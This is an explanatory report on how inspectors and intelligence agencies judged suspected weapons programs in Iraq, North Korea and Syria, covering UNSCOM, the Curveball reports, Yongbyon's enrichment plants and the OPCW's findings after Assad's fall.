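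Iraq flatly denied trying to order strains of anthrax known to suit weapons, but a supplier confirmed that it had. Iraq also lied to the seller of a fermenter about its destination, which was Al Hakam. That plant had a costly air filtration system that animal feed production does not need. When inspectors asked for the ventilation plan of another building there, the Iraqis said they had lost that page.

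None of this was direct evidence of a weapon, but UNSCOM had tested Iraq's innocent explanations against independent records, and those explanations had failed. In April 1995 it told the Security Council there was a "high risk" that Iraq had produced biological agents. The method depended on Iraq buying its supplies abroad, from companies whose governments were willing to help.

### What Hussein Kamel's defection added

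UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, told a closed UN meeting about the growth medium in February 1995, and Wright (1995) reported it in the press the next day. General Hussein Kamel, who often gets the credit for exposing the biological program, did not leave Baghdad until 7 August.

In spring 1995 Iraq refused to discuss its biological program. UNSCOM's *Ninth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1995) recounts that Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz offered to settle the matter in late June if UNSCOM and the IAEA first reported that Iraq's other weapons files were closed, which would have helped Iraq get sanctions lifted. On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive program and had produced large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam. It still denied putting any agent into weapons, and repeated the denial on 4 August in what it called a full, final and complete disclosure.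 It also threatened to stop cooperating if the Security Council made no progress toward lifting sanctions by the end of August.

Ten days after Kamel left, Iraq told Ekéus to disregard that disclosure. It admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents just before the 1991 war, and blamed Kamel for hiding this from the rest of the government. On 20 August Ekéus complained publicly that he had not received a single document. Shortly afterward, as Ekéus was on his way to his plane, an Iraqi general asked him to stop at a farm he said belonged to Kamel. The team found boxes of weapons documents there in a locked chicken house, according to UNSCOM's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995). Most of the half-million pages concerned the nuclear program, and UNSCOM thought the biological papers were only a fraction of what must have existed.

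UNSCOM did not interview Kamel until 22 August, after Iraq had made these disclosures. UNSCOM's record of the meeting, *Note for the File* (1995), shows Ekéus often stating what he already knew and Kamel confirming it. When Kamel said there had been very few biological warheads, Ekéus asked whether there were 25, and Kamel said yes. Kamel dismissed as a joke the claim that the documents had been hidden at his farm.

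Iraq disclosed its filled weapons and several more agents and sites, and handed over the papers, because it feared what Kamel might reveal. But UNSCOM had already worked out from trade records that Iraq had probably produced biological agents, and had pressed Iraq into admitting it.

### The destruction without records

Kamel also told his interviewers, "All weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed." This was essentially true. Iraq said it had destroyed its biological weapons in the summer of 1991 on an oral order, and none of its representatives could remember the exact date. After the 2003 invasion, an American-led search team, the Iraq Survey Group, concluded that Iraq had at first meant to keep part of the program. The Silberman-Robb Commission's *Case Study*, part of an American inquiry published in 2005, reports the group's finding that Saddam Hussein ordered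 the destruction because inspections were more intrusive than he had expected.

Resolution 687 required Iraq to destroy its weapons under international supervision. Iraq instead destroyed them in secret, which left inspectors without the best evidence that they were gone. Inspectors later examined remnants of bombs and warheads. Soil from Al Hakam contained raised levels of anthrax spores, as one would expect if Iraq had dumped agent there, but the samples couldn't show how much it had dumped or whether it had kept some.

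Iraq had also used the destruction to help hide its secret production of missile engines. In 1992 it said it had destroyed 89 long-range missiles the previous summer, when the real number was 83. After UNSCOM discovered this in 1995, it had to question every other figure Iraq had given for weapons destroyed without witnesses.

UNSCOM (1999) reported that it could not produce a material balance for the biological program because it had no firm figures for either side of the balance. By 2003, inspectors had still not verified what happened to about 2,160 kilograms of growth medium, according to the Project on Defense Alternatives. Some of the discrepancy came from an earlier false declaration by Iraq. A former worker in the program told the Iraq Survey Group that about 550 kilograms of medium that Iraq had declared "lost" was used to make undeclared anthrax before the 1991 war. The gap in the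 accounts was real, but it was poor evidence that Iraq still had weapons in 2003.

### How suspicion became certainty

UNSCOM's inspections ended in 1998 after years of disputes over access. Iraq had kept inspectors out of some presidential sites and protested when they visited military and security offices. This made Western governments suspect that Iraq was hiding weapons, but Iraq also feared that inspectors were spying. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* concedes that UNSCOM's close ties with some governments created a strong perception that it was under American influence.

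Without inspectors, American intelligence agencies had no reliable way to tell what Iraq was doing at its dual-use plants. They also remembered badly underestimating the earlier program. The Silberman-Robb Commission traced how the agencies' judgments changed.

| Date | American judgment of Iraq's biological program | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 1991 war | Iraq might have made up to 1,000 liters of agent (it later declared about 30,000) | Limited intelligence |
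| 1997 | Iraq was hiding parts of the program and would probably wait to resume production | Iraq's admissions of 1995 |
| 1999 | Iraq was "revitalizing" the program | Past conduct and activity at dual-use plants |
| December 2000 | Iraq might have produced new agent, but analysts could not confirm it | Curveball |
| October 2001 | Iraq was producing at least three agents | Curveball |
| October 2002 | Iraq "has" biological weapons ("high confidence") | Curveball and three apparent confirmations |

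"Curveball" was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile plants. That service refused to let Americans question him, but it passed his statements to the Pentagon's human intelligence service, which circulated almost 100 reports based on them between January 2000 and September 2001. The Pentagon service did not try to vet him. Its officials later said that they were only a "conduit" and that judging his reliability was the job of the analysts who read the reports. The analysts gave his stories too much weight because the stories matched what they already believed.

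Three other people each gave one report that seemed to confirm the mobile plants. An Iraqi exile group had introduced one of them to the Pentagon, which warned in May 2002 that he was a fabricator. But nobody withdrew his report, and analysts were using it again by July. Another took back his story after the war.

Secretary of State Colin Powell described the mobile plants to the Security Council on 5 February 2003. He had tried to remove doubtful material from the speech, but nobody told him that CIA officers had serious doubts about Curveball. The CIA did not formally call the reports fabricated until May 2004.

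Analysts treated other evidence similarly. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, which most American agencies thought were for enrichment centrifuges. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the new tubes were also for rockets, analysts described this as a cover story. Their suspicion was reasonable given Iraq's history, but if they counted a denial as evidence of deception, nothing Iraq said could have changed their minds.

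The Silberman-Robb Commission did not blame US intelligence agencies for suspecting, as other major intelligence services did, that Iraq had kept some weapons. Unlike the yellow rain charge, the charge against Iraq concerned a government that inspectors had repeatedly caught lying about the same weapons. The commission objected that a sensible hypothesis had "hardened into a presumption", and that the agencies did not tell policymakers how little evidence supported it.

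### What the inspectors and the inquiries found

Inspections resumed in November 2002 under UNMOVIC. In 2003 its teams visited facilities that Iraq had linked to its old biological program and found no evidence of prohibited activity. They could not declare Iraq free of biological weapons, because gaps in its accounts remained and inspectors had been absent for four years before inspections resumed.

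By then Iraq was trying to work out what it had destroyed in 1991. In February and March 2003 it gave UNMOVIC its first findings on the quantities of agent, bombs and warheads. The invasion began on 20 March.

Around the same time, Kamel's claim that Iraq had destroyed everything became public. Democracy Now! reported that a CIA spokesman called *Newsweek*'s account of the interview "incorrect, bogus, wrong, untrue". Officials had some reason to distrust Kamel, because in the same interview he denied that Iraq had begun a crash program to build a nuclear weapon in August 1990, which Iraq had admitted. But his account of the destruction agreed with Iraq's declarations and with the traces that inspectors had found. It deserved at least as much weight as the testimony of an engineer whom American officials had not been allowed to question.

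After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no biological stockpile and no mobile plants. Two captured trailers, which the CIA had called probable mobile plants in May 2003, were almost certainly for making hydrogen. The group concluded that Iraq's ambitions for a large biological weapons program had effectively ended in 1996, when Iraq demolished Al Hakam under UNSCOM's supervision. It also found no significant chemical stockpile and no attempt to restart the nuclear program after 1991. It judged that the aluminum tubes were for rockets. American agencies had been right that some of Iraq's missiles exceeded the UN range limit.

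They were also partly right about Saddam's intentions. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the Survey Group concluded that he wanted to end sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild his weapons programs. That was a reason to keep monitoring Iraq, but it did not mean that Iraq had weapons in 2003.

The Silberman-Robb Commission called the episode "a major intelligence failure" and found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. It had no authority to investigate how officials used those judgments. In Britain, Lord Butler's 2004 review found no deliberate distortion, but concluded that the government had relied on the intelligence more heavily than its quality justified. John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry concluded in 2016 that the government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty and that nobody had properly challenged the intelligence.

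A more accurate estimate might not have prevented the war. Stieb's *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides historians into those who think the Bush administration mainly feared Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, and those who think it mainly wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the second group is right, the intelligence mattered less to the decision.

### Why Iraq could not clear itself

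Iraq badly wanted sanctions lifted and had no weapons left to protect, yet it did little to convince the inspectors. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, attributes this partly to Iraq's early lies. Sanctions would continue if Iraq kept denying its past programs, but admitting more would expose those lies and make other governments even less willing to lift sanctions.

In the spring of 1991, Iraq's weapons scientists advised declaring everything, because thousands of people had worked on the programs and inspectors could go anywhere. In a lecture based partly on Iraqi officials' private papers, Braut-Hegghammer (2023) said that Kamel overruled them and chose to declare only what foreigners probably knew already. After that, Iraq usually admitted something only when inspectors had found evidence of it. Each admission suggested there was more to find, so even a truthful statement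 would have been hard to believe.

Iraq also had no guarantee that honesty would be rewarded. The Security Council would decide when Iraq had done enough, and several of its members had just fought a war against Iraq. According to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, the main obstacle was that the United States could not convince Iraq that it would ever let the sanctions end. By late 2002 the risk was even greater, because a new confession about an old program might have given Washington another argument for invading.

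Braut-Hegghammer also argues that Saddam had less control over his officials than outsiders assumed. When he decided to give inspectors what they wanted, ministers spent hours pleading with their staff to obey. Some employees hid documents, including centrifuge designs, in their gardens because they hoped to profit from them or expected the regime to fall. Inspectors had difficulty telling scientists who hid papers for their own reasons from those who did so under orders.

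A rival explanation is that Saddam deliberately left other countries unsure about Iraq's weapons to deter Iran from attacking. He told an FBI interrogator in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react to his refusal to readmit inspectors. When UNSCOM asked Kamel why Iraq had at first kept some of its missiles and chemical weapons, he answered, "Our main worry was Iran."

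Kamel was talking about weapons that still existed in 1991. His answer shows why Iraq wanted to keep them, but it isn't evidence that Iraq later bluffed about having them. Saddam's remark is better evidence of a bluff, but it concerned the years when he was keeping inspectors out. It does not explain why Iraqi officials still seemed evasive after he let them back in, told the UN that Iraq had no such weapons and ordered his staff to cooperate.

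Fear of Iran may therefore help explain why Saddam went four years without inspectors, while the cheater's dilemma better fits the last months before the war. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence has its own weakness, since former officials have an interest in saying they tried to cooperate. But she also found that some of Saddam's senior officials did not believe him when he told them Iraq had no weapons.

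## North Korea's uranium enrichment under the 1994 Agreed Framework

In October 2002, an American diplomat accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. That same month, American intelligence agencies wrongly stated that Iraq had biological weapons. The accusation against North Korea was largely correct, but no American saw a North Korean enrichment plant until 2010.

The core of a nuclear bomb is made of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor, and workers then extract it chemically from the used fuel, which is called reprocessing. This process is hard to hide. In a Security Council briefing published by the IAEA (1993), the agency's director general, Hans Blix, said that each kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic meters of waste, while a few kilograms of the metal are no bigger than a fist.

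Enriching uranium in centrifuges requires no reactor and leaves little waste. The machines fit in an ordinary factory building and use far less electricity than the electromagnetic method Iraq chose.

### The mismatch of 1992

North Korea's first dispute with the inspectors was about plutonium. In May 1992 it declared that it had reprocessed fuel only once, in 1990, extracting a small amount of plutonium from damaged fuel rods. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste, which should have matched if both came from that one batch. But some of the waste appeared to come from producing plutonium that North Korea had not declared, and the waste from producing the declared plutonium appeared to be missing from what inspectors had seen. Blix compared the samples to two gloves from different pairs. The samples suggested several rounds of reprocessing, but inspectors could not tell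 from them whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

The inspectors then looked for the missing waste. In September 1992 two IAEA officials visited a building near the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon. Their hosts told them it had one story, and they saw only military equipment. Satellite photographs taken during construction showed a lower floor, which landscaping had since hidden. Other photographs showed that the North Koreans had covered a probable waste store with earth and planted trees and shrubs on it.

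The *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records that North Korea refused further visits partly because the agency was using information from a third party. In March 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT.

### What the freeze covered

The Agreed Framework postponed this dispute in October 1994. Inspectors monitored the five frozen facilities, and about 8,000 spent fuel rods stayed in storage. Kerr (2002), in *North Korea Admits Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, reported American estimates that North Korea had separated enough plutonium for one or two weapons before the freeze and could extract enough for about six more from the stored fuel within six months. North Korea also stopped work on two larger reactors. In *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker (2010) reported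 seeing cranes dismantling the one at Yongbyon, which had been close to completion in the mid-1990s.

The Agreed Framework restricted uranium enrichment only through North Korea's 1992 declaration with South Korea, which banned it. The declaration, reproduced in the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*, provided for inspections by a joint commission, but each side could inspect only places that the other agreed to. The two Koreas never carried out such an inspection, so the enrichment ban had no working verification of its own.

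### The evidence of secret enrichment

Hecker believes that North Korea began working on enrichment in the 1970s or 1980s but made a serious effort only after dealing with Abdul Qadeer Khan in the 1990s. Khan ran Pakistan's main enrichment laboratory and a black-market network that sold centrifuge technology. According to research that Hecker cites, North Korean specialists trained at Khan's laboratory. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, at first denied that his country had traded nuclear technology for North Korean missiles. In his 2006 memoir, he wrote that Khan had sent North Korea nearly two dozen centrifuges. These were far too few to make material for a bomb, but North Korean engineers could copy them.

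Selig Harrison, an American journalist and scholar, discussed most of the other early evidence below in his article *Did North Korea Cheat?* (2005). He doubted that the evidence proved very much.

| Date | Evidence | Its limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1990s | Some intelligence on nuclear dealings with Pakistan, which the Clinton administration raised with the Pakistani government | American officials had no specifics to cite |
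| 1999 | An attempt to buy two frequency converters, which control a centrifuge's power supply, from a Japanese firm | Enough only for a pilot plant |
| 2001 | Efforts to buy centrifuge materials in large quantities | The CIA published few details |
| June 2002 | A CIA assessment that Pakistan had supplied centrifuge prototypes and blueprints | The CIA did not know how many centrifuges North Korea had made from them, if any |
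| November 2002 | A CIA report to Congress that North Korea was building a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by mid-decade | The CIA published no specific evidence of the plant |
| April 2003 | A 22-ton shipment of aluminum tubes, part of a 200-ton order, which France, Germany and Egypt stopped | No proof that North Korea received any of the order |
| 2003 | An attempt to buy three more frequency converters, which Japan blocked | A production plant would need hundreds |

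The tubes North Korea tried to buy matched the type used in Pakistani centrifuges, which made them better evidence than the ones Iraq had tried to buy. The blocked purchase shows that North Korea wanted the tubes, but it may not have obtained any.

The CIA dated the centrifuge effort to about 2000. An account in the Nautilus Institute's collection dates its start to the late 1990s and says American agencies concluded in the summer of 2002 that the program existed. By either account, serious suspicion arose within about five years of the program's start.

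### What Kang Sok Ju said

James Kelly, the assistant secretary of state for East Asia, arrived in Pyongyang on 3 October 2002 and accused North Korea of running a uranium enrichment program. North Korean officials called the charge a "fabrication", according to the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Discloses Secret Nuclear Arms Program*. The next day Kelly met Kang Sok Ju, the first deputy foreign minister, who had signed the Agreed Framework for North Korea.

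American officials quoted Kang as saying, "We have a nuclear weapons program and more." In the U.S. State Department's *Kelly Says U.S. Has Not Made Final Decision on N. Korea* (2002), Kelly said Kang made it clear that enrichment "was something that North Korea was proceeding with". Harrison reports that North Korea's foreign minister later gave a different account, in which Kang said that his country was "entitled" to such a program, or to "an even more powerful one", to deter an American attack, and that it would neither confirm nor deny the details.

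The two versions differ less than the dispute over them suggests. In both, Kang responded to the accusation defiantly and did not deny it. An American who had just presented evidence of a secret program could easily have heard a claim of entitlement as a confession. The Bush administration nevertheless announced his response as an admission, so much of its public case rested on an ambiguous conversation.

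North Korean officials remained ambiguous about whether the country had an enrichment program. In April 2004 a vice foreign minister denied that it had one, and in August a colleague said, "We are entitled to have it for peaceful purposes." A general told Harrison that his government wanted to keep the world guessing because doing so "strengthens our deterrent posture".

### Harrison's objections

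Harrison thought the Bush administration had treated a worst case as a fact, as it had with Iraq. He mainly objected that it had blurred the difference between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium. Low-enriched uranium fuels light-water reactors like those the United States had promised North Korea, and the NPT allows countries to make it under inspection. A uranium bomb needs highly enriched uranium, which takes much more work to produce. Harrison cited the physicist Richard Garwin's estimate that 1,300 high-performance centrifuges would have to run for three years to make enough for one simple weapon.

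Harrison doubted that North Korea could manage this with its unreliable electricity supply. Robert Alvarez, a former American official who had inspected North Korean sites under the freeze, was also skeptical. Harrison suggested that North Korea might have wanted only to make its own reactor fuel, or might have scaled the project back. He conceded that any enrichment effort broke the 1992 declaration and therefore, "technically", the Agreed Framework.

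Harrison also believed that Washington raised the uranium charge to scare its allies out of contacts with North Korea. Japan's prime minister had visited Pyongyang less than three weeks before Kelly, and South Korea was planning rail links with the North. The timing fits his explanation, but a confrontation in October would also be expected if US intelligence agencies had reached their conclusion that summer.

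American agencies also disagreed. In 2004, The Vindicator's *U.S. to raise estimate of suspected weapons* reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency expected the uranium program to be operational by the end of that year, while the State Department's analysts were the most skeptical. KPBS's *Questions Arise over 2002 CIA Report on N. Korea* (2007) reported that Joseph DeTrani, a senior intelligence official, had told the Senate that the United States was less sure than before. The agencies still had high confidence that North Korea had tried to acquire enrichment technology, but only moderate confidence that the effort was continuing.

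### What Hecker saw in 2010

On 12 November 2010 North Korean officials showed Hecker and two Stanford colleagues two long halls of centrifuges at Yongbyon from an observation deck. Hecker had expected a few small cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges. His guide, the plant's chief process engineer, said the plant had 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades and was already producing low-enriched uranium for a small reactor under construction nearby. Hecker could not confirm that the plant was running, but he thought it was or soon would be. On his six previous trips, officials had denied that the country had any enrichment activities.

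Hecker had been in the same building in February 2008, when it was a disabled fuel rod factory. His hosts said they had started converting it in April 2009, the month North Korea expelled the inspectors who had returned in 2007. Getting so many centrifuges working usually takes much longer than nineteen months, which suggests the engineers had practiced somewhere else. Nobody outside North Korea had detected the plant, although it stood in the middle of the country's best-known nuclear site. Hecker worried most about a second, hidden plant set up to make bomb material.

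The visit disproved Harrison's view that large-scale enrichment was probably beyond North Korea. It also made DeTrani's caution of 2007 look excessive.

The evidence at first gave more support to Harrison's distinction between reactor fuel and bomb material. Hecker thought the plant looked designed mainly for civilian power, and its stated capacity suited the new reactor. But he calculated that the same centrifuges could make up to two tonnes of low-enriched uranium a year or, if engineers rearranged the cascades, up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Outsiders therefore could not rely on the distinction without regular access to the plant.

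Harrison's criticism of the CIA's forecast is harder to judge. No public evidence shows a North Korean plant producing weapons-grade uranium by the mid-2000s. However, outside analysts identified another enrichment site in 2018, at Kangson near Pyongyang, and dated its main building to about 2002. If North Korea installed centrifuges there soon afterward, the CIA was closer to the truth than Harrison claimed.

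His strongest surviving argument is that the plutonium at Yongbyon was a known and immediate danger, and that Washington should have dealt with it first.

### How the freeze ended

On 14 November 2002 the United States and its allies suspended the oil shipments. In December North Korea disabled the monitoring equipment at the frozen sites (IAEA, *Report by the Director General*, 2002) and expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003, restarted its reactor and reprocessed the stored fuel. In October 2006 it tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from that fuel. Hecker estimated that by 2010 it had 24 to 42 kilograms of plutonium, enough for four to eight simple bombs.

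There were good reasons to confront North Korea. It was accepting oil in return for freezing one route to a bomb while secretly working on the other. If the United States had kept supplying oil without objecting, North Korea would have learned that only the sites inspectors could see counted. Enrichment plants are also easy to hide and duplicate, so pressure had the best chance of working before the first one was finished. American hostility does not fully explain the cheating. According to a commentary from the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, the program apparently began while North Korea was trying to persuade President Clinton to visit.

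A simpler argument for preserving the freeze was that inspectors were guarding enough plutonium for about six bombs, which North Korea could extract in months, while the CIA estimated that the uranium plant might start operating only in the middle of the decade. The Agreed Framework also gave Washington a less drastic penalty than stopping the oil, because North Korea could not receive the key nuclear parts of its promised reactors until it satisfied the IAEA. Kerr reported that this stage was about three years away. The United States could have withheld the parts and demanded access to suspected enrichment sites while continuing the oil shipments and keeping the inspectors in place.

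The United States also had something to offer in negotiations, because it was behind on its own commitments. Builders poured the first concrete for the promised reactors only in August 2002 and did not expect to finish the first one before 2008, five years after the target date. The *Agreed Framework* (1994) also committed the United States to reduce trade barriers within three months and to give formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In October 2002 North Korea's foreign ministry complained about the reactor delays, continuing sanctions and threats of pre-emptive attack. A leaked Pentagon review from that January had listed the country as a possible nuclear target. Oil deliveries were continuing, with a shipment on 18 October.

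Delays in building the reactors don't excuse a secret enrichment program. But that month North Korea also offered to address American security concerns in return for a nonaggression treaty, and Secretary of State Colin Powell refused to negotiate over dismantling the program. North Korea might have abandoned the freeze anyway, since Kelly said his hosts had told him they considered the framework "nullified". Even so, stopping the oil was a poor choice because it risked the part of the agreement that was working, and the United States had no other means of stopping the enrichment.

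North Korea continued to complain about the reactors after the agreement ended. In 2010 a senior official at Yongbyon told Hecker that the country had given up its own reactors for the American ones, and that the unfinished buildings had become "ruined concrete structures and iron scrap".

### The enrichment sites known in 2026

IAEA inspectors have not been in North Korea since 2009, and the agency relies mainly on satellite images and published material. According to an article in the CIA's journal, most of what outsiders have since learned about the program is what the government chose to reveal.

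The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) lists Yongbyon, Kangson and Kusong as North Korea's suspected uranium enrichment sites. South Korea's unification minister said in 2025 that four plants were running every day, according to ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026).

Yongbyon now has a second enrichment plant. In June 2026 state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un walking between rows of centrifuges at a new factory but did not give its location. Davenport (2026), in *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*, reported that construction of a matching building at Yongbyon had begun in December 2024. The IAEA compared the photographs with satellite images taken during construction and concluded that they showed the Yongbyon building. Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon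 Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says* (2026) reported that the agency found the building could hold up to 28 cascades on two floors. The agency also saw signs that enrichment had begun in January in an annex at Kangson.

North Korea no longer presents the program as a source of reactor fuel. Kim said in June that the country's capacity to make weapons-grade material had more than doubled in five years. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) reports an estimate by VERTIC, a research group in London, that the two Yongbyon plants and Kangson could together produce about 375 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year. That is more than nine times Hecker's figure for the 2010 plant. North Korea still makes plutonium too. Davenport cites an estimate that the country has about 60 warheads.

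In November 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, reported another extension, this time to the plant that Hecker had visited. AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026) quoted him as saying that construction had been under way since mid-September and that the outside was complete by late October, but he did not say what was inside.

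## Syria's false declaration and the weapons found after Assad

North Korea expelled its nuclear inspectors twice. Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria instead gave up a large chemical arsenal and went on negotiating with inspectors for a decade, but it kept back weapons that they found only after he fell from power.

### The bargain of September 2013

After the sarin attack on Ghouta in August 2013, President Obama prepared to bomb Syria and asked Congress to approve. On 9 September a reporter asked Secretary of State John Kerry whether Assad could do anything to avoid an attack. Kerry said Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but that he wasn't about to. Russia, Syria's most powerful ally, took up the idea the same day. By 14 September the American and Russian foreign ministers had agreed on a plan in Geneva, and Syria had applied to join the Chemical Weapons Convention.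 Syria did so to ward off airstrikes, according to the Associated Press (2026), and never admitted using chemical weapons.

On 27 September the OPCW's Executive Council set the terms, and the Security Council made them binding in Resolution 2118. Syria declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons and 27 production facilities. According to Kimball, the operation that followed disposed of 1,308 metric tons of chemical agents. Much of this consisted of ingredients that Syria had not yet turned into finished weapons.

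The chemicals had to be driven through a civil war to the port of Latakia. The last declared shipment left on 23 June 2014, nine months after the Security Council's vote. An American ship neutralized the most dangerous chemicals at sea, and plants in several countries destroyed the rest. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that none of the chemicals removed in 2014 remain, and that inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities.

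This was a considerable achievement because Assad's forces could no longer use those chemicals in the war, and looters could not find them when his government collapsed. Kimball says Syria gave up the "vast majority" of its arsenal. That is probably right, but nobody can calculate the share without knowing how much Syria kept.

### How inspectors came to doubt the declaration

In 2014 the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team to clear up gaps in Syria's declaration. Its members held rounds of talks with Syrian officials in Damascus, took samples and interviewed people who had worked in the program, then compared the results with what Syria had declared.

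Some of the gaps in Syria's declaration were large. In 2014 Syria admitted that it had left out a plant for making ricin, a toxin. Samples from a military research site contained traces of sarin and VX, two nerve agents, which Syria had not declared there and could not convincingly explain. Syria said it had converted about 2,000 chemical bombs into conventional ones and then used or destroyed them, but inspectors could not confirm this. It also declared that one production facility had never made chemical weapons. Inspectors concluded from samples and other evidence that the facility had made nerve agents or loaded them into munitions.

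None of these gaps proved that Syria still had weapons. A trace of nerve agent can date from long before 2013, and an army at war may well lose track of old bombs. Iraq's accounts had similar gaps in 2003, when it had no weapons left. But Syria's explanations kept changing, and each time the government amended its declaration, it conceded that the previous version had been wrong. By the time Assad fell, it had made 20 amendments without satisfying the inspectors, according to Mishra in *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile*.

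The team opened 26 issues and has resolved seven. The OPCW says the other 19 involve potentially "large quantities" of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions.

Syria could also slow the work by controlling who entered the country. From 2021 it refused a visa to the team's lead technical expert, and the OPCW would not let Syria choose the inspectors. The 25th round of talks, due in spring 2021, did not take place until late 2023. The UAE Mission to the UN welcomed the round as a sign of continuing dialogue, though the main issues remained unresolved. Syria could claim to be cooperating by meeting inspectors occasionally, without answering their questions.

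In July 2021 Syria told the OPCW that an Israeli airstrike had destroyed two gas cylinders that were evidence from the 2018 attack on Douma. Inspectors had examined the cylinders at a site about 60 kilometers away from the reported strike and had told Syria not to move them.

### Why nobody asked for a challenge inspection

Governments never jointly explained why they did not request a challenge inspection in Syria. One likely reason is that they thought they had an easier route. The Executive Council's decision of September 2013 let any OPCW member state name a site that it believed had been part of the program, and the OPCW was to inspect it unless its director-general found the request unwarranted. Member states could use this route without making a formal accusation, but inspectors still needed Syria's cooperation to reach the site safely.

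A government also had to know where to send the inspectors. Bombs and rockets are easy to move, and the rules let the host keep a team out of the site for up to 108 hours after it arrives. If the inspectors found nothing, Assad could have presented the result as proof of his innocence, and after Iraq few governments wanted to risk wrongly accusing another state of hiding weapons. The accuser might also have had to reveal its intelligence sources. The war made inspections dangerous too. Armed men had attacked an OPCW convoy in May 2014.

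These are good reasons to choose a site carefully, but they don't fully justify eleven years without a request. If Syria had refused, it would clearly have broken the treaty, and no one would have needed to interpret samples or count missing bombs to show it. Even so, the penalty would have been uncertain. Resolution 2118 had threatened measures against Syria if it did not comply, but in February 2017 Russia and China vetoed an attempt to impose sanctions over chemical weapons.

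### The loss of voting rights

OPCW members could act without the Security Council, though they could impose only weak penalties. After the organization's investigators blamed the Syrian air force for the March 2017 attacks, two of them with sarin, the Executive Council concluded in July 2020 that Syria had not declared and given up its whole chemical weapons program. Abdulghany explains in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that if Syria had done so, it could not have used sarin in 2017. The attacks therefore showed that the declaration was false, which gaps in the paperwork had not done.

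The Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the attacks and any weapons it still had, and to resolve the open issues. Syria did none of this. On 21 April 2021 the members suspended its rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office in the organization. Newsday reports that no member had faced such a sanction before.

Syria could still attend meetings and submit documents, and it remained bound by all its duties under the treaty. The suspension recorded the members' judgment but did Assad little harm. When he fell more than three and a half years later, his government had still not completed any of the three measures.

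### What opened after December 2024

Rebels took Damascus on 8 December 2024, and Assad fled to Russia. Within days, the OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, contacted the new foreign minister through Qatar's ambassador to the Netherlands. Arias went to Damascus in February 2025, and inspectors followed in March. The inspectors got visas, security escorts and full access to the sites they asked to see, including parts of the research center that had long been central to the program.

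The new government inherited Syria's treaty obligations, including the duty to declare weapons that its predecessor had hidden. Its officials had not built the program and did not know where everything was. The OPCW had information on more than 100 suspected locations besides the 26 that Assad had declared. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General Under Agenda Item 6(C)* (2025), Arias warned that Syria could not secure all of them and that some probably held leaking weapons too dangerous to move. In October 2025 the Executive Council agreed that Syria could destroy such weapons on site if inspectors could verify the work and preserve evidence for prosecutions.

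The first important find was small. A laboratory detected a chemical warfare agent in samples that inspectors took from decayed, buried barrels in August 2025. More samples, taken in January 2026, contained a second agent. The UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* mentioned evidence of a "highly toxic nerve agent" at an undeclared site, probably referring to the August samples.

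The documents may prove more valuable than the samples. Syria handed over 34 sealed boxes of papers in January 2026 and three more in March, the latter containing over 7,500 pages. Syria's UN ambassador said that by June the total had passed 60,000 pages. Inspectors were also interviewing the program's former experts, who no longer had to fear Assad's security services.

In March the US and Israeli war against Iran forced the inspectors to leave Syria for several weeks. They returned in April, and early in May a team began visiting undeclared sites in central Syria and near the northern coast. It found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, said there were more than 70 munitions, as well as ingredients for sarin, according to Hit 96.7's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons programme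 recovered*. Syrian teams had been searching with the inspectors for months.

Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta in 2013. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that the bombs matched those used in two attacks in the spring of 2017. Under the convention, a munition designed to carry a chemical agent is a chemical weapon even when empty, so Syria should have declared all the rockets and bombs.

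Russia's delegate told the Security Council in June that the OPCW was assigning blame too quickly and had "long ago compromised itself", according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). It was fair to ask who had controlled the weapons, because seventeen months had passed since Assad's fall and the new government had an interest in discrediting him. But inspectors had been questioning Syria's declaration since 2014, and they found the weapons at several sites, along with supporting documents. A mistake or a planted cache is much less likely than the OPCW's long-standing explanation that the declaration was incomplete.

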